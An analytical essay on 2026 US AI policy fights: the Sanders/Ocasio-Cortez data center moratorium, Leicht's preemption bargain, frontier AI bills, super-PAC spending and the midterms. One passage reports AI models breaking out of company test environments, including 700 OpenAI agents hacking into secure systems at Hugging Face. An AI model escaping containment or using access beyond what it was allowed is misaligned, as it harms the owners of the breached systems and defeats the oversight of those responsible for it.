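Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, 2026. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites experts' warnings of catastrophe.

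The bill would stop the construction of new data centers. The House version would also stop the expansion of existing ones, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Building could resume only after Congress passed laws on many subjects. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, these include government review and approval of AI products, job displacement and the use of union labor in construction. w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026) also lists requirements to share the gains with workers and to protect communities and the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards. An AP report that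 PBS carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

Leicht thinks this wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because AI fits its case against corporations. In his view, safety advocates introduced the two sponsors to the subject earlier and supplied some of the language. He wishes advocates had first worked out what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose about AI and workers.

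A few days after the announcement, he argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He believes AI is developing under unusually favorable conditions. Progress depends on enormous data centers, so governments know which companies to watch. Several private firms compete for the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause could end these conditions, and whoever restarted development might do so under worse ones.

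Leicht also thought the bill had the wrong supporters. Hawley soon expressed sympathy with its sponsors' concerns, which made its supporters an alliance of both parties' populist wings. Earlier ideas that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit card interest, had made almost no progress. Moderates don't want to defend a proposal that comes from both fringes, and Leicht expected them to condemn the pause because doing so was an easy way to show that their own AI bills were not hostile to growth.

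If such an alliance did somehow win, Leicht thinks it would produce the wrong kind of pause, because groups worried about jobs or the environment would capture the movement and decide the details. Their politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take far longer, so the most likely result would be a halt in the United States alone. Computing power, money and researchers would then gradually move abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. He considers this worse than no pause at all. The bill's export limits don't reassure him, since supply chains can move over time and other countries already own many chips. Even a treaty could fail if one country stayed out and became a haven for AI companies.

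### A pause advocate's reply

A supporter of a pause answered the essay section by section, and Leicht responded to some of the objections. The critic argued that a pause is meant to buy time to improve present conditions, not to start again under random new ones. Leicht granted that he had not developed this point well, but he doubted that AI companies, which rely on investors' expectations of growth, would survive a pause in their current form. He added that other groups would still know that advanced AI was possible, and might look for ways to build it that need fewer visible data centers.

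The critic also questioned whether current conditions are so good, since competition between companies encourages a race, and the winner's nationality doesn't matter if the race ends in extinction. This disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, because someone who expects disaster on the current path has much less to lose from changing course. Leicht's essay does little to settle that question.

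The critic predicted that the national security establishment would oppose a pause by the United States alone, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international version. Leicht replied that this would require security officials with enough power to delay a popular law for months or years, but too little power or interest to kill it. He also found it hard to imagine a campaign that won over 60 senators but not the president. His reply is partly convincing, but the critic had a good answer to it. He said that Congress would probably pass something so drastic only if many people believed that AI might replace humanity, and that those people would care about what other countries were building.

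Leicht's other statements support the critic here. In *Seductive Salience*, he put the chance that the sponsors' policies would succeed at "basically nil". In August he told ChinaTalk that nobody would pass a law that crashed the stock market on their watch. So even by his own estimate the disastrous pause is very unlikely, and the more immediate worry is how supporting the bill affects safety advocates' standing.

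Leicht and the critic also argued about how much influence those advocates have. The critic found it odd to suppose that advocates could popularize a pause but not shape it, and said they should try to steer the anti-AI movement, since it was coming anyway. Leicht agreed that it was coming, but worried that advocates could damage the case for taking catastrophic risk seriously by attaching it to a movement they were too weak to direct. That position is coherent, and easier to defend than the suggestion that advocates might cause a ruinous pause.

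Leicht wants transparency rules first, then independent assessments of AI companies, then narrow laws to fix whatever problems the assessors find. The critic asked what would happen if the assessors found that only a global pause could make the risk acceptable. Leicht did not respond, and his plan does not cover this case. Even so, an assessor's finding would probably persuade more moderates than a protest does.

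### The moderates who appeared later

In March, Leicht claimed that the pause had no moderate counterpart. He based this on the reaction of Democrats like Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, who dismissed the bill within hours with labels such as "idiocy" and "China First".

This described Congress fairly but left out the AI companies. The sponsors' announcement, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, cited two executives with milder positions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies did too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. In June, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown.

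The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* made the milder position much more visible. More than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Amodei and the letter's signatories are the kind of moderates Leicht had said were missing, since they share the pause movement's worry but want softer measures.

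It is much less clear that the Sanders bill helped them. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* links recent calls to slow development to a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of company test environments. In one, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure provider. Engineers who had watched this happen had reason to be cautious even without the bill.

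Leicht's prediction that moderates would borrow the more popular worries has held up better in Congress. Apart from the frontier AI bills of late 2026, much of the response to anger about data centers has concerned electricity prices. Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill on these prices in February, before the moratorium bill existed. In September, a Senate Democrat blocked a House-passed bill on energy costs because he thought it was too weak (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). In November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broad energy bill with a provision that would make data centers pay for the power and grid improvements they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The provision could lower household bills without making AI safer.

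By August, Leicht had revised his position somewhat. He told ChinaTalk that there was a "good version" of slowing down, in which companies coordinate to move some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He thought a broad populist base would support limits on data center construction and that "you'll even get some moderates interested."

He still opposed an indefinite pause. He expected that if unemployment reached 10%, voters would demand that companies stop deploying AI, but companies could still develop stronger models internally. He had made a similar forecast to Pethokoukis in *The political economy of AI* (2025), saying that job losses might bring a crackdown on commercial deployment. He also feared that a long freeze would halt US progress in a field where the country leads while China built up its chip industry. A treaty would have to limit that industry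 too, and inspectors could hardly verify compliance. The objection about China has much less force against Amodei's proposal than against the Sanders bill, because a wait of two or three months between models would give China little time to catch up in chips.

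## Federal legislation, election money and the coalitions Leicht proposes

Amodei's plan depends on Congress, and so does the bargain Leicht has promoted since the autumn of 2025. Safety advocates would accept broad preemption of state AI laws in exchange for strict federal rules on the most advanced models, and would agree not to add rules on other harms to the bill.

The policy writer Dean Ball had proposed a version of the deal in which safety advocates would mainly get a federal copy of SB 53. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht considered this too little, because the advocates already had SB 53 and would risk their alliances. He thought they needed at least light testing of models before release, or rules that apply to an AI company as a whole.

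### Why he wanted a deal early

Leicht believed that safety advocates and accelerationists were both about to lose influence, though many safety advocates thought time was on their side because they were gaining on the accelerationists. He expected that as more voters noticed AI, politicians would listen mostly to groups concerned with jobs and children, which had little reason to fight for a rule about catastrophic risk. If safety advocates attached such a rule to a child safety bill, negotiators could drop it as soon as doing so would win over the industry or a hesitant legislator.

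The advocates also faced a rich new opponent in Leading the Future, a super-PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had set up with an initial $100 million. (A super-PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) It planned to copy Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super-PAC, which had scared Congress by defeating a few critics. Leicht imagined Leading the Future's staff phoning congressional offices, mentioning the money, and reading out a list of safety groups to avoid. He thought most offices would go along because few voters cared about frontier safety.

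He wanted the negotiations to begin in private. Safety groups with close ties to other causes could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. This advice is in tension with his warning earlier that year about policy groups that officials catch being insincere. Leicht admitted that advocates would harm their relations with allies if they showed interest in a deal and it then failed. He still thought a failed attempt worthwhile because it would show accelerationists that safety groups were not their worst enemies.

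### A forecast in three phases

In the fall of 2025, supporters of preemption tried to get it without a bargain by adding it to the must-pass annual defense bill at the last minute, but they failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365. Leicht noted that even the order's supporters saw it as a stopgap until Congress acted. Experts disputed its legality, and Leicht thought long court battles might leave it with only a vague chilling effect on the states.

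In January 2026 Leicht forecast deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats could expect better terms and more credit in the next Congress and could keep campaigning on the issue until then. He thought the best chance of winning them over was to attach preemption to a child safety bill so strong that nobody would want to vote against it in an election year, but he doubted that accelerationists would manage to write one.

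Leicht expected a short window for AI legislation after the new Congress convened in January 2027. He thought few legislators would then be content to have done nothing about AI, and that Trump would probably sign what they passed because a veto would hurt Vice President Vance's presidential hopes. Leicht was less sure that the law would be good. He advised advocates to build frontier AI policy into measures that voters cared about. For example, a child safety law could require tests for deception and sycophancy (flattering users) instead of age checks.

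The window would close again around late 2027, when presidential candidates start looking for issues that set them apart. A candidate who wants to campaign on AI has a reason to keep Congress from settling the matter first.

In the autumn, Leicht had called waiting for the new Congress a gamble not worth taking, because he expected less room for frontier policy after the midterms. A few months later, he saw the start of that Congress as his best hope.

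Leicht's forecast about Congress was right. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three more bills that had no timetable for a vote. But Leicht was wrong to expect little policy outside Congress beyond litigation over the executive order. By early June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Trump had signed a new order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Illinois had passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether companies follow their own safety plans.

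### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that came close to Leicht's bargain. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presented the text for comment before a formal introduction.

Safety advocates would have gained a good deal from the 269-page draft. According to Transformer, it gave $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI Safety Institute, and adopted transparency rules similar to those of California and New York. It also required frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. These auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, which goes beyond the Illinois bill. The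 draft did not force companies to follow the auditors' advice, though a Trahan aide said the final bill would.

In return, the industry would get a three-year override of state laws on the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate model development. States could still regulate how people deploy the models. Development and deployment are hard to separate, and Transformer warned that the clause might block some child safety laws without an adequate federal replacement. The clause would also have stopped states from making their frontier safety laws stricter.

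The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labor groups. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and some senior Republicans found the preemption too narrow.

Many safety groups also opposed the draft, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, a network of super-PACs that supports AI regulation. It ran an advertising campaign against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

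Leicht attributes the campaign to two decisions. The group wanted to defeat a premature deal quickly because it believed that state laws and growing public concern would bring a better offer later. It had also committed itself to the broad alliance that beat the moratorium, most of whose members, such as unions and child safety groups, would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models. He calls both choices reasonable and concedes that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway.

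Leicht objects to the effect on other legislators. One who takes catastrophic risk seriously but disagrees with the usual safety groups about privacy, copyright or the economy might be willing to make an uncomfortable trade. After seeing what happened to Trahan, that legislator may expect an attack ad for trying.

Despite the ads, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill centered on oversight of frontier models, on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors and says that the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The ads did not silence other Democrats either. In October, Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) reported a "plethora" of new legislative ideas. Leicht's worry still holds in a narrower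 form, because Trahan later gave up the trade that had brought the ads, but her party had won Congress by then, which is reason enough to stop making concessions.

There was also a serious case against the draft on its merits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary that LawAI republished from Lawfare, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption and wanted Congress to fix it. Ads based on that argument would have told legislators what to change, but the campaign Leicht describes mainly told them that touching preemption was dangerous.

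### More money for the same few groups

In *The Flood*, in July, Leicht turned to a larger problem with money. Employees of the leading AI companies were about to become very rich as their companies went public, and many of them wanted to spend on AI safety. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

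Washington had only a handful of safety organizations with the staff and reputation to use large donations. Leicht says the donors disagree about nearly everything else. Some want companies to keep their strongest models in-house, while others think gradual public release is the only safe approach. Some would nationalize the companies. If the donors all give to the same few groups, many will fund positions they do not hold.

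Concentration also helps the opposition. When AI safety consists of a few similar organizations with overlapping donors, an opponent can easily describe it, raise money against it and attack any candidate who takes its help. Leicht argues that because the effort attracts so much attention, a fraction of its spending can be enough to cancel it out.

His example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Public First, which Anthropic had backed, spent money to elect him. Leicht mentions $19 million spent for Bores but doesn't say how much came from Public First or how much Leading the Future spent against him. The attacks brought Bores national television coverage and donations. Micah Lasher, whom Leicht calls the presumptive nominee from the start, won anyway.

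Leicht had predicted in January that Bores would probably lose, simply because the field was crowded. The result is therefore weak evidence of the power of either side's money, and he thinks nobody has a compelling story about it. He is more concerned about the politicians who watched the race. He says congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI, and some candidates refused to engage with the subject.

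He expects the two super-PACs to keep opposing each other in the same districts, because each wants to deny the other a victory. But Transformer reported in June that both planned to spend in support of Kevin Hern, a Republican congressman in Oklahoma.

### An AI safety PAC in every backyard

Leicht proposes many separate groups, each suited to a different party, faction or kind of donor. The idea goes back to *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, in his *Threading the Needle*, where he mostly gave advice about arguments and institutions. By July 2026 he was also talking about super-PACs.

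A candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, as long as the donor has no roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology might accept narrow rules for frontier AI but avoid the usual pro-regulation groups. A left-wing populist would reject money from AI companies. A law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Leicht thinks all three kinds of legislator must be able to explain to their own voters why they supported it.

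Leicht would accept some fighting among safety groups. Nobody knows yet which safety policy is best, and he would rather see the groups argue in Congress than unite behind a program that might pass and then not work. He advises future donors to announce early what they would fund, so that experienced political staff can build organizations before the money arrives. The donors would have to give up some control, because such staff will not take tactical orders from safety funders.

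Supporters of one concentrated effort have a strong argument that safety advocates should put everything into the coalition that can win. They expect Democrats to write the rules for AI, and they say no Democrat can win a majority against labor, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. Leicht answers that political money soon stops buying much. Some is needed to find a message that suits a politician and make it safe to use. After that, extra money goes into winning elections, where $19 million may achieve little, as New York showed.

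One lost primary is weak evidence for that, especially since he had expected his preferred candidate to lose. His argument about messages is better, because a law under a Republican president needs support from people a single coalition would drive away.

It is less certain that many groups would look independent. Sacks and his allies easily connected Humans First to the Center for AI Safety, and they could do the same with twenty new organizations funded by employees of two companies. Leicht thinks real quarrels between the groups would make the charge less believable. He also admits that the plan may seem elitist, and says he would have preferred to work on campaign finance reform. But he argues that the money is coming regardless, and that it does less harm spread across the political field than concentrated on a few races.

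### What he tells the industry

Leicht asks the accelerationists for similar restraint. In *A Coalition For The Future*, he reflected on The Curve, a Berkeley conference where people from both camps discussed the preemption bargain in autumn 2025. He wrote that few of the people he spoke to would have refused the deal had it been theirs to make, but that each side suspected the other of a trick. He urged both to stop treating the other's defeat as a main goal. That October he also published *The Devil You Know*, which re-examined the tech right. He later wrote, restating the point of an essay from that fall, that many people with an interest in AI policy should want the accelerationist project to survive, even if they are less enthusiastic about AI than he is.

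By April 2026, Leicht thought the accelerationists were wasting their chance. He argues in *Failing the Future* (Leicht, 2026) that they were good at delaying laws, but that delay kept them from shaping the laws that would eventually pass, because an industry that denies the need for any rule can't credibly propose a better one. In the meantime, he thought, careless companies would cause harms that turned more voters against AI. He expected moderates to enter the 2028 primaries with no answer to an opponent who calls for a pause.

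So he wants the industry to help pass a fairly substantial law in 2027, with at least an active labor policy and some outside oversight of AI companies. The law must be strong enough that a moderate can campaign on having regulated AI, and companies must not spend the negotiations forcing their friends to weaken it. He would also move election money from attacks to support for such moderates. Leicht thought that attacking Bores was a mistake even from the industry's point of view, because the typical Democrat from a safe district would soon be more hostile to AI than he was. (Bores made a less convincing friend of the industry by June, when New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium that he had co-sponsored.)

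Leicht did not expect Leading the Future to take this advice, and hoped that more moderate donors would start their own groups. Leading the Future gave them some reason to in June, when its nonprofit arm admitted to being behind several fake Twitter accounts, including one for an invented anti-AI activist who posted violent rhetoric. The nonprofit called the accounts parodies run by an outside vendor. OpenAI had distanced itself from Leading the Future earlier that week.

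AI companies began to offer their own proposals. In June, OpenAI asked for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models, but without the power to block their release. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Leicht wanted companies to shape legislation by admitting the risks, and Anthropic talks about those risks more than any other AI company.

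### What the midterms showed about money

Democrats won control of Congress in November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, while pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the super PACs' largest bet of the general election lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed.

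The best figures on election spending combine AI with cryptocurrency. The two industries' super-PACs spent $250 million, much of it on the most competitive races. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the side with the industries' money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by November 4. The super-PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They could still advertise a long list of winners because they also backed many candidates who were always going to win, as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

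Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans did badly in general, and many of these candidates might have lost even if AI companies had spent nothing. Leicht had warned in January that ordinary political noise would drown out most of the signal about AI.

Still, Leading the Future did not become another Fairshake. Leicht expected this in April, but it weakens his argument from the previous autumn, when he urged safety advocates to compromise partly because the super-PAC could destroy their standing in Congress. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October, AI super-PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

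### The bills on offer in December

By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards, although it adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent auditors but requires approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.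 It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

On paper, then, the advocates who rejected the June draft were offered much better terms. State laws would remain in place, and the federal government would gain the power to block models. In November, California also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies, which a three-year override of laws on model development might well have prevented.

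Waiting was only part of the reason; the Democrats' victory and a year in which AI became visibly more dangerous also helped. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The advocates could not have counted on the victory or the growing danger when they refused to bargain. Still, all three December bills are about frontier safety, which Leicht had expected public concern to push aside in favor of jobs and children.

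None of the three bills is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy, and the other two have none. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined her revised bill, so by dropping the override she may have lost the Republican partner she had in June. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, its main provisions would start shortly before the 2028 presidential election.

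Refusing the June draft probably sacrificed little, because neither party's leaders in the House wanted it. Part of what the draft offered is happening without Congress, as the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. However, a president can withdraw such a demand far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

Leicht's bargain is still under discussion. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state laws while imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Any bill in 2027 will need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. If Republicans ask for preemption in return, safety advocates will again have to decide whether to accept it, and by then they may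 have stronger state laws to lose.
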